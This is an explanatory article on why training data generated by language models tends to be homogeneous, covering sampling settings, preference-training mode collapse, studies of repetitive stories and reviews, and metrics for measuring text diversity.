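# Homogeneity in training data generated by language models

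## What is generated training data, and what makes it homogeneous?

Generated training data, often called synthetic data in the literature, is text that a language model writes and developers use to train another model. The model that writes the text is the generator, and the model trained on it is the downstream model. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) sort such data into five types: labels for existing texts, judgements about which of two texts is better, instructions, simulated conversations and free-form text.

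A generated dataset is homogeneous when its examples resemble one another more than examples of the real task do. For example, a thousand generated customer complaints that all concern late parcels are a poor sample if real customers also complain about refunds and rude staff. Similarity is not a fault when real examples share it, as when every weather report mentions the weather.

### Why developers generate data, and how much

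The most obvious reason to generate training data is to save money. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, describe language models as cheap, fast and always available compared with crowd workers, the paid online annotators who wrote many earlier datasets. Developers can also use generated text where real text is scarce or contains personal details that can't be released, as in medicine. Generating text also gives them more control over what the data contains. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, point out that developers can prompt for particular attributes, styles and edge cases, whereas with text from the web they have to take what they find.

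Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, it learns to answer questions and carry out tasks through instructions, preferences and rewards. Both stages now use a large amount of generated data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call it a standard component of pretraining. The largest published figures are recent. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) used about 10 trillion generated tokens in a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for a model trained on 17 trillion in total. These figures are available only for developers who publish their training recipes, and few do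 so in detail.

Much of this text is based on existing material. DatologyAI, for example, produced about 6.5 trillion of its tokens by rephrasing web text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) separates semi-synthetic data, such as augmented web pages and new solutions to existing problems, from fully synthetic data, where a model generates both the task and the solution. This distinction matters for homogeneity because a rewritten page keeps the subject of the original, while the subject of an invented page comes from the generator. *It's All Training* (2026) presents models of 56 million parameters and upward trained only on text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Niklaus and colleagues got better results by mixing generated text with original web text.

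*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how generated data has gone from a niche technique to a core component of post-training. The K2 Team's own pipelines, for instance, supplied three quarters of the task transcripts that its models learned from after pretraining, with other companies' models writing some of the tasks and answers. The team warns that at the scale of trillions of tokens, generated data easily falls into a few repetitive patterns, so diversity became the main constraint on the team's design. These patterns can appear in a single round of generation, without the repeated training on model output that leads to model collapse.

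### From prompt to dataset

Suppose a developer wants a cheap model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, a task known as natural language inference. Each training example consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,000 such pairs written by human annotators, a dataset known as SNLI. The developer has no budget for annotators, so they generate 1,000 pairs with a language model instead.

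The developer writes a prompt that explains the task and defines the labels, and may include a few sample pairs. The generator returns some new pairs, and the developer asks for more. The training set for *STILTS-NLI* (2026), a plain-English interface to table-processing software, came from repeating the request "please generate 100 more examples". *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) sent the same prompt ten times and asked for ten items each time, because a single request for 100 returned an unpredictable number. Nothing in this kind of procedure prevents later batches from repeating earlier ones.

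Only the sampling varies from one request to the next. A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 therefore makes likely tokens even more likely. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

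Suppose the generator has written "The" and gives "journalist" a probability of 0.7, "lawyer" 0.2 and "beekeeper" 0.1. With temperature and top-p both set to 1, a thousand draws yield about 700 journalists, 200 lawyers and 100 beekeepers. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, generated their data with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. At those values, a thousand draws yield about 857 journalists, 143 lawyers and no beekeepers. A higher temperature would bring the beekeepers back, but van Duijn and colleagues note that it also produces more incorrect text.

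Developers then filter the generated text, and the downstream model trains on what is left. Van Duijn and colleagues list the usual stages: removing near-duplicates, discarding incoherent text, checking the format, and having another model score the rest. Some developers do far less. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a filter that removed only documents of extreme length.

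Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, used a much more careful version of this procedure. They gave a generator 18 sample texts from eight domains, such as news and film reviews, and asked for new domains and texts. They then looked through about 1,000 outputs and picked 38 domains by hand. This selection mattered because the generator's first outputs leaned heavily towards certain kinds of internet forum. The generator then wrote premises for each domain at two lengths, and a second model, trained on human-written pairs, added a hypothesis and a label to each premise. This produced 684,929 examples.

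### What the 1,000 pairs ought to contain

Take the premise "The journalist interviewed the senator". A useful dataset would surround sentences like this one with hypotheses of several kinds.

| Hypothesis | How it differs from the premise | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The journalist put questions to the senator. | paraphrase | entailment |
| The journalist did not interview the senator. | negation | contradiction |
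| The senator interviewed the journalist. | role swap | neutral |
| The journalist did not ignore the senator. | negative wording, compatible meaning | entailment |
| The senator did not enjoy the interview. | negative wording, new information | neutral |

A negation denies something, usually with a word such as "not", "no" or "never". A role swap exchanges the person who acts and the person acted on. The swapped sentence here has the same words as the premise, so a model that uses only which words occur cannot tell the two apart. The pair is neutral by the definition above, because one person interviewing another does not rule out the reverse. An annotator who assumed that both sentences describe the same event might well label the pair a contradiction, so a dataset needs one convention for such cases.

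Two examples form a counterfactual pair when they differ by a minimal edit and have different correct labels. For example, "The journalist put questions to the senator" follows from the premise, while "The journalist put no questions to the senator" contradicts it. A downstream model trained on both may learn to attend to the word "no".

### Four ways to be homogeneous

The 1,000 pairs could cover too few topics. If the premises are all about journalists, senators and lawyers, the downstream model isn't trained on any sentences about plumbing or chess. Hosseini and colleagues had this problem when their first outputs drifted towards forums, and they could see it by reading a sample.

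Repeated phrasing is a separate fault, because a dataset can cover many subjects and still phrase everything the same way. "The plumber inspected the boiler" and "The bishop blessed the ship" are about different subjects, but both fit the template "The [occupation] [verb] the [noun]". Specific phrases can also recur. Proebsting and Poliak had three language models write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's premises, using the original crowd workers' instructions. The training set with GPT-4's hypotheses had 133,629 pairs, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred in it more than 10,000 times. GPT-4 used the phrase as a stock way to contradict premises about people doing something else.

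Generated data can also lack whole linguistic patterns. The 1,000 pairs might cover every trade and use a hundred sentence templates, yet contain no role swaps, or no negated sentences. Counting topics or distinct words would not reveal the gap, since a role swap adds no new words. Developers do try to include such patterns. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) lists negation and quantifiers (words like "all" and "some") among the things that generated inference data is meant to supply.

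The hardest fault to notice is a gap in label coverage, which is how fully each label appears with each kind of wording and content. The 1,000 pairs may contain plenty of negation, but only under the label contradiction. The training data would then have no examples like the last two rows of the table, where "not" appears with entailment and with neutral. In the hypotheses that Proebsting and Poliak obtained from Mistral 7b, "not" was common, and 94% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. A hypothesis can contradict its premise without using "not". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates contradiction with a man who is running code and therefore cannot be asleep. Even the number of examples per label can be uneven. Hosseini and colleagues report that an earlier dataset, WANLI, had only 15% contradictions, although its makers had shown the generator the three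 labels in equal numbers.

These faults often occur together, but fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the others. For example, prompting for more topics may produce texts on new topics that still follow the same template.

### Correct examples, poor dataset

In a homogeneous version of the 1,000 pairs, every premise reads like "The journalist interviewed the senator", with different professions. The 334 entailment pairs restate the premise in vaguer terms ("A journalist spoke with a politician"). The 333 contradictions insert "not". The 333 neutral pairs add a purpose ("The journalist interviewed the senator to finish a story"). An annotator checking the pairs one at a time would approve all of them.

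A downstream model could label this set perfectly without reading the premises. It would only need to answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not", "neutral" if it contains "to", and "entailment" otherwise. That rule wrongly labels "The senator interviewed the journalist" as entailment and "The journalist did not ignore the senator" as contradiction. Training on the 1,000 pairs would not have penalised either mistake.

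The example is invented, but its features appear in real generated data. When Hosseini and colleagues tried a smaller generator, its entailed hypotheses were often just part of the premise, and some of its contradictions only added a negation. In Proebsting and Poliak's GPT-4 data, the most frequent word that gave away the neutral label was "to", and 85% of the hypotheses containing it were labeled neutral.

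Proebsting and Poliak also measured the extent of such giveaways. They first checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of those in the human-written SNLI, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral 7b's. Taken individually, GPT-4's labels were therefore at least as reliable as the human ones. Proebsting and Poliak then trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. If hypotheses contained no clues to the label, such a classifier could do little better than guess among three labels. Even the human-written hypotheses contained clues, since accuracy on them was 72%, but it was between 86% and 96% on the data from the three language models.

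Those generators date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and deliberately did no filtering, so the figures describe raw output rather than the data a careful developer would release. The two researchers leave open how much worse a model trained on such data performs. The figures do show that accurate labels are not evidence of variety. Zhang and colleagues treat validity and diversity as separate qualities of a dataset, each with its own metrics.

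Checking generated data for correctness can make it less varied. The K2 Team left most of its generated pretraining text unverified because it reasoned that a long solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, and that strict checking would discard those steps and narrow the data. This argument is reasonable for long documents, but it doesn't apply to a set of 1,000 sentence pairs with one label each, where a wrong label spoils the whole example. The developer of such a set has to check the labels and the variety of the examples separately.

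## Why does one model repeat its topics and phrasings?

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) asked four language models for a story 20,000 times, using five short prompts such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. More than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Repetition on this scale has several causes. Separate requests are independent of one another, sampling settings remove rare words, examples in the prompt influence the output, and post-training concentrates probability on a few typical answers. Researchers agree that post-training matters but disagree about whether it creates the repetition or only exposes it.

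### Separate requests draw from the same distribution

When a developer sends the same prompt 1,000 times, the generator starts from the same probabilities each time. No request includes the earlier responses, so a topic that has already come up 400 times is no less likely to come up again. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, contrast this with a conversation in which the model sees its earlier answers and each new one depends on them. When they asked models to name a US state in separate requests, the models kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas.

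The number of topics to expect from separate requests is easy to calculate. Suppose the generator writes about topic i with probability pᵢ. One draw misses that topic with probability 1 − pᵢ, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The topic therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all topics gives the expected number of distinct topics:

Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

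Suppose a generator can write about 510 topics. One has a probability of 0.5, nine have 0.05 each, and the remaining 500 have 0.0001 each. The table compares this generator with one that gives all 510 topics the same probability.

| Examples generated | Distinct topics, skewed generator | Distinct topics, even generator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 438 |
| 10,000 | 326 | 510 |

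Generating more data from the skewed generator widens the coverage, but very inefficiently. After 1,000 examples, the next example has only a 4.5% chance of being about a new topic. Another 1,000 examples would add about 43 topics, and roughly 950 of those examples would be about the ten topics the dataset already covers well. Even with 10,000 examples, half the dataset is about a single topic, and each of the 500 rare topics has one example on average.

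Real distributions can be about as skewed as this one. In Hamilton and Mimno's stories, the lighthouse was by far the most common setting, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of just 11 words. Phrasing is skewed too. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, using 70,680 different prompts covering 248 subjects and 15 poetic forms. The wording repeated even though the subjects varied. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

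The models in that experiment had a large vocabulary but rarely used most of it. Each rhymed at least 3,794 different words, yet the most frequent 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all content-word occurrences, depending on the model. In 1,442 published poems by people, the share was 25%. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a collection of a million poems contains many more rare words than a small one, so its top 1% includes more words.

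### Truncated sampling removes rare words

Top-p sampling can make the rare topics in the example above impossible to generate. Suppose that the generator chooses the topic with a single word, and the developer sets top-p to 0.95. The ten most likely topics have a combined probability of 0.95, so the software discards the other 500. Ten thousand examples then cover ten topics instead of 326, and further requests will never produce the discarded topics.

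This calculation overstates the usual effect, because a generator can often introduce a topic with several different words, and a word below the cutoff in one sentence may be above it in another. How much rare vocabulary a real dataset loses to truncation is still unknown.

Developers have good reason to truncate, because the tail contains errors as well as rare topics. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) had Llama-2-chat write book reviews at a high temperature of 1.5. With top-p truncation at 0.9, 99.4% of the reviews passed a coherence check, compared with 51.2% without truncation.

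### Examples in the prompt anchor the output

The samples in a prompt convey the format, but they can also influence the content. Fortier, Chen and West tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) on base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. To get metaphors, they had the model complete a sentence such as "time is ...". Without samples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors, including "Life is a journey with no final destination", most of the completions compared time to a river or a thief.

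None of the three samples mentioned time, rivers or thieves, but their conventional style was apparently enough to produce conventional answers. When Fortier and colleagues used samples about nature, the completions moved towards nature, with comparisons to mist, seeds and fog. Unusual samples reduced the repetition moderately. The experiment covered only metaphors about five subjects, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect in other tasks. Still, it suggests that if a developer shows the generator three sentence pairs about journalists, the output may copy their topic and style as well as their format.

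### How preference training sharpens the distribution

Post-training usually has two or three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference training, it learns to write answers that annotators prefer when they compare several. Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Post-training concentrates the model's output on a few typical answers, an effect researchers call mode collapse.

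Zhang and colleagues trace part of this collapse to the annotators. They cite psychological research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and call the resulting tendency typicality bias. If annotators have this bias, preference training will reward typical answers even when other answers are just as good.

The argument can be made exact. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y before preference training. This model is called the reference, and because it learned from a huge amount of text, its probability serves as a measure of how typical an answer is. Let t(y) be the true quality of the answer. The reward is then

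r(y) = t(y) + α log p(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. When α is zero, only quality counts. When α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

Preference training looks for new probabilities q(y) that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the reference. It maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The weight β sets the penalty for moving away. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the derivative must be the same for every answer:

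r(y) − β log [q(y)/p(y)] − β = constant

Solving for q(y) shows that it is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward adds a factor of exp(α log p(y)/β), which equals p(y) to the power α/β. The result is

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(t(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels out. Preference training then raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1. If α is positive, this power is greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already more likely.

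If three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, then the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing by this total gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most typical answer has become more likely and the other two less likely, although it is no better than they are. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect.

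The effect is much greater when the distribution is already skewed. If the 510 topics from the earlier example are equally good, squaring their probabilities raises the probability of the most common one from 0.5 to 0.92. A thousand examples then cover about 10 topics instead of 58, and ten thousand examples cover barely more than that.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every answer that is possible under the reference model, however rare, keeps some probability. This matches the poems, where the models' rare words did turn up in a large enough sample. But a developer who generates 1,000 examples is very unlikely to see a topic with a probability of one in 27 million, like the rare ones here after squaring.

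### How strong is typicality bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed how likely each answer was under two base models. A logistic regression showed that the likelier answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Going from an unusual answer to a typical one, a difference of two standard deviations, raised the chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

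The bias also appeared in four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the likelier one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of these datasets, UltraFeedback, has ratings from GPT-4 rather than people, so the bias isn't confined to human annotators.

These results are good evidence that raters reward typical text, but weaker evidence that they do so regardless of quality. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so some of the measured bias could be a preference for better answers.

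The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula, because the derivation uses the log probability of a whole answer, whereas the regression used the average per token. For an answer of 100 tokens and a β of 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7 if it applied to the whole answer's log probability, but only about 1.06 if it applied to the per-token average. To find the size of the sharpening in real models, researchers have to measure the models' output.

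Collapse can also occur without annotators. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the objective itself. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the rest, a model earns the highest average reward by giving that answer every time, and the KL penalty only weakens this tendency. The two explanations are compatible, since typicality bias would help determine which answer scores slightly higher.

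A similar bias may enter when developers use a language model as a judge to filter generated data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. Such a filter could discard unusual examples that have nothing wrong with them.

### Book reviews and code in *Generative Monoculture*

Wu and colleagues compared generated text with human text on the same task. They call it generative monoculture when an attribute, such as the sentiment of a review, varies less in the generated text than in the human text the model probably learned from.

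One study took ten human reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads and had several models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier judged whether each review was positive or negative. Only 2.8% of the books had an average score above 0.95 from human reviewers, where 1 means that every review was positive, but all of them did when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the reviews. The generated reviews of a given book also covered a narrower range of topics than the human ones.

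Three of the models share the same pretraining, so they can be compared before and after alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and safe. Llama-2 has had only pretraining, Vicuna adds supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-2-chat adds both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The share of books with an average above 0.95 was 5.9% for Llama-2, 44.7% for Vicuna and 82.1% for Llama-2-chat. Wu and colleagues conclude that preference training does the most damage. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is clear enough, but Vicuna and Llama-2-chat also learned from different example answers, so preference training may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

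For code, Wu and colleagues used 100 easy programming problems to compare correct human solutions with correct solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The generated solutions used a narrower range of algorithms, and a plagiarism detector found high similarity among them but none among the human solutions. Fewer mistakes alone can't explain the narrower range, because the comparison included only correct solutions. The models were also more than twice as accurate as the average human programmer, and their solutions generally ran faster. They may therefore suit a company that wants working code, but a training set built from them would lack alternative solutions.

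Wu and colleagues also tried simple ways to make the reviews more varied, with little success. They raised the temperature as high as 1.5 and switched off truncation. They also started each review at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, and asked for reviews in the style of ten celebrities, such as Margaret Atwood and Serena Williams. The celebrity prompt helped the most. For Llama-2-chat, it reduced the share of books with overwhelmingly positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the 2.8% for human reviews. Higher temperatures left a large gap and produced many incoherent reviews. Truncation therefore can't be the main reason these reviews are so uniform.

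### Newer comparisons of base and post-trained models

The models in that study are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers to each, and groups answers that share much of their wording. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the post-trained model's formed 3.58. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), the diversity of OLMo-2-7B's output fell at every stage of post-training.

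Using a larger generator doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models from two families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, write stories beginning "Once upon a time". They measured how much the stories varied in features such as location, genre and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models wrote less varied stories. Springer and colleagues think this is because larger models fit the narrow set of example answers used in post-training more closely. Consistent with this, training on more example answers reduced diversity further.

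If example answers cause much of the narrowing, typicality bias in preference data can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' own measurements support this. They had a 70-billion-parameter base model and the Tulu 3 models built on it write poems, and scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. The larger drop in percentage points came before the model had seen any preference data, although each stage removed about half of the remaining diversity.

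*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) looked more closely at the role of the training data. It compared, on 15 tasks, three types of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, all trained from the same base. The Think version learned from step-by-step solutions written by two other language models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

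| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The two teacher models are the most likely reason for Think's steep early loss of diversity. This is a case of homogeneous generated data, since language models wrote the example answers and the trained model became more uniform than its base. The broader sources then restored some of the diversity in Instruct, but preference training removed it again. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of their diversity but were much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

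Karouzos and colleagues add two qualifications. First, meaning narrowed, but wording often did not. In creative writing, Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counts distinct phrases could easily miss the narrowing in meaning. Second, some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When only correct answers counted, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

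### Evidence that the repetition starts earlier

Fortier and colleagues argue that post-training reveals preferences the model acquired in pretraining. Their simplest evidence is that one short phrase can make a base model repeat itself. They imitated a chatbot's tone by putting "Sure! Happy to help." before the request for a metaphor. The base version of Llama 3.1 then compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, and the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

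They also tested whether fine-tuning can create a new preference. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including a single metaphor for each of the five subjects. When that metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, the fine-tuned model used it in 48% to 92% of its answers. When the metaphor was odd, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it and continued to write about rivers. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to adopt it. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new preference, but this takes more data than strengthening an old one.

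This evidence can be partly reconciled with the other comparisons, because the same base models gave varied answers without the chatbot phrase or the well-known samples. A base model has learned from many kinds of writing, and the typical helpful answer is only one of them. Post-training makes the model write that way all the time, which would explain why the repetition is latent in the base model but much more visible afterwards. The pretraining data of some base models may also have included chatbot answers, which Fortier and colleagues suggest is a reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

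Neither explanation easily accounts for the lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's training data, which is public, and found that the stock words were uncommon at every stage. The name Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in published novels, 52.7 times in the stories OLMo 3 saw during post-training, and 2,428 times in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words, although the share that did rose from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that many of the other stories were unsuitable to imitate because they involved copyrighted characters or adult content, and that post-training steered the model towards the few harmless ones. If they are right, a small number of inoffensive examples can determine what a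 model writes about by default, even when the rest of its training data is varied.

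## How is homogeneity measured?

A dataset can be varied by one measure and repetitive by another. In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning made the wording of a model's output more varied but its meaning less varied. Developers therefore need separate measures for phrasing, sentence structure, meaning and topics. They usually also need separate counts to detect missing negation and gaps in label coverage.

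*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses three components of diversity from fields such as ecology and economics. Variety is the number of categories in the data, balance is how evenly the examples fall into them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. A thousand complaints about parcels, refunds and rude staff have more variety than a thousand about parcels alone, but if 990 of the complaints in the mixed set concern parcels, the balance is poor. Complaints about late, lost and damaged parcels also fall into three categories, but these are more alike, so the disparity is lower.

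### Repeated phrasing

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words.

| Measure | Calculation | Value for repetitive text |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | different n-grams ÷ all n-grams | low |
| Type-token ratio | different words ÷ all words | low |
| N-gram entropy | −Σ p(g) log p(g), where p(g) is the share of n-gram g | low |
| Self-BLEU | average BLEU score of each text against all the others | high |
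| Compression ratio | file size ÷ file size after compression | high |

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in reference translations. Self-BLEU scores each text in a dataset using the rest of the dataset as the reference. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out that the computation this takes grows with the square of the number of texts, so a million texts would need about a trillion comparisons. Compression takes much less computation. Programs such as gzip replace repeated strings with short pointers to an earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends the compression ratio because it is faster to compute and correlates strongly with older scores. It suggests reporting self-BLEU as well, since the two correlate only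 weakly.

Suppose a dataset consists of four sentences, "The plumber inspected the boiler" twice and "Snow fell overnight" twice. It contains 12 two-word sequences, of which 6 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.5, which correctly reflects the duplication. But a dataset of "The plumber inspected the boiler" and "The bishop blessed the ship" has a distinct-2 of 1, the highest possible value, because no two-word sequence repeats, even though both sentences follow the same template. These measures also count paraphrases as new material, because they compare only the words.

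### Repeated sentence patterns

To find templates, researchers replace each word with a tag for its part of speech. The plumber and the bishop sentences both become determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) defines a template as a sequence of four to eight tags that recurs at least a chosen number of times. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) measures a dataset by the share of texts with at least one common template and by the number of templates per token. Developers can also compress the tags instead of the words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that this separates human from generated text.

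Part-of-speech tags do not show whether a dataset is missing role swaps, because "The journalist interviewed the senator" and "The senator interviewed the journalist" have the same sequence of tags. Tags are also unreliable for detecting negation, because the usual English tag set gives "not" the same tag as ordinary adverbs. For example, "The plumber did not inspect the boiler" has the same sequence of tags as "The plumber did quickly inspect the boiler".

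### Similarity of meaning

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The most common summary for a dataset is the mean over all pairs. For M texts with embeddings h₁ to h_M, Zhang and colleagues define it as

2/(M(M − 1)) × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

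A lower mean indicates more varied content.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that estimates how many different items a dataset effectively contains. It starts from a matrix K that lists the similarity of every text to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. For n texts, dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy:

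VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For the four sentences above, assume that duplicates have a similarity of 1 and that plumbers and snow have a similarity of 0. The matrix K is then:

| | Plumber 1 | Plumber 2 | Snow 1 | Snow 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plumber 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by 4 turns each 1 into 0.25. A two-by-two block of 0.25s has the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, so the whole matrix has the eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The zeros add nothing to the entropy, which is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = log 2. The score is the exponential of the entropy, which is 2, the number of different sentences. It would be 1 for four copies of one sentence and 4 for four unrelated sentences. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of the score that give more or less weight to rare items.

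The mean similarity contains less information than the Vendi Score. The four sentences form six pairs, two with a similarity of 1 and four with a similarity of 0, so their mean is 1/3. Four different sentences with a similarity of 1/3 between each pair have the same mean, but their Vendi Score is 3.46.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They changed one component of diversity at a time, for example by drawing the sentences from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The Vendi Score's average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77. The best measure, Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings in a graph, reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. No measure responded to only one component, so a low score doesn't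 show whether a dataset has too few topics or an uneven mix of them. The results also varied with the embedding model, and one trained to represent style was useless for measuring variety of meaning.

### Negation barely changes an embedding

Embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which human raters considered almost equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine embedding models gave the original sentence a higher similarity to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same similarity. One model gave 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

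Cao then compared each sentence in a large set of sentence pairs with its partner and with its own negation. When people had rated the partner 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Even when the rating was above 0.8, the negation was closer about 23% of the time. One small word can affect the similarity score even less in a long sentence. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a 44-word sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

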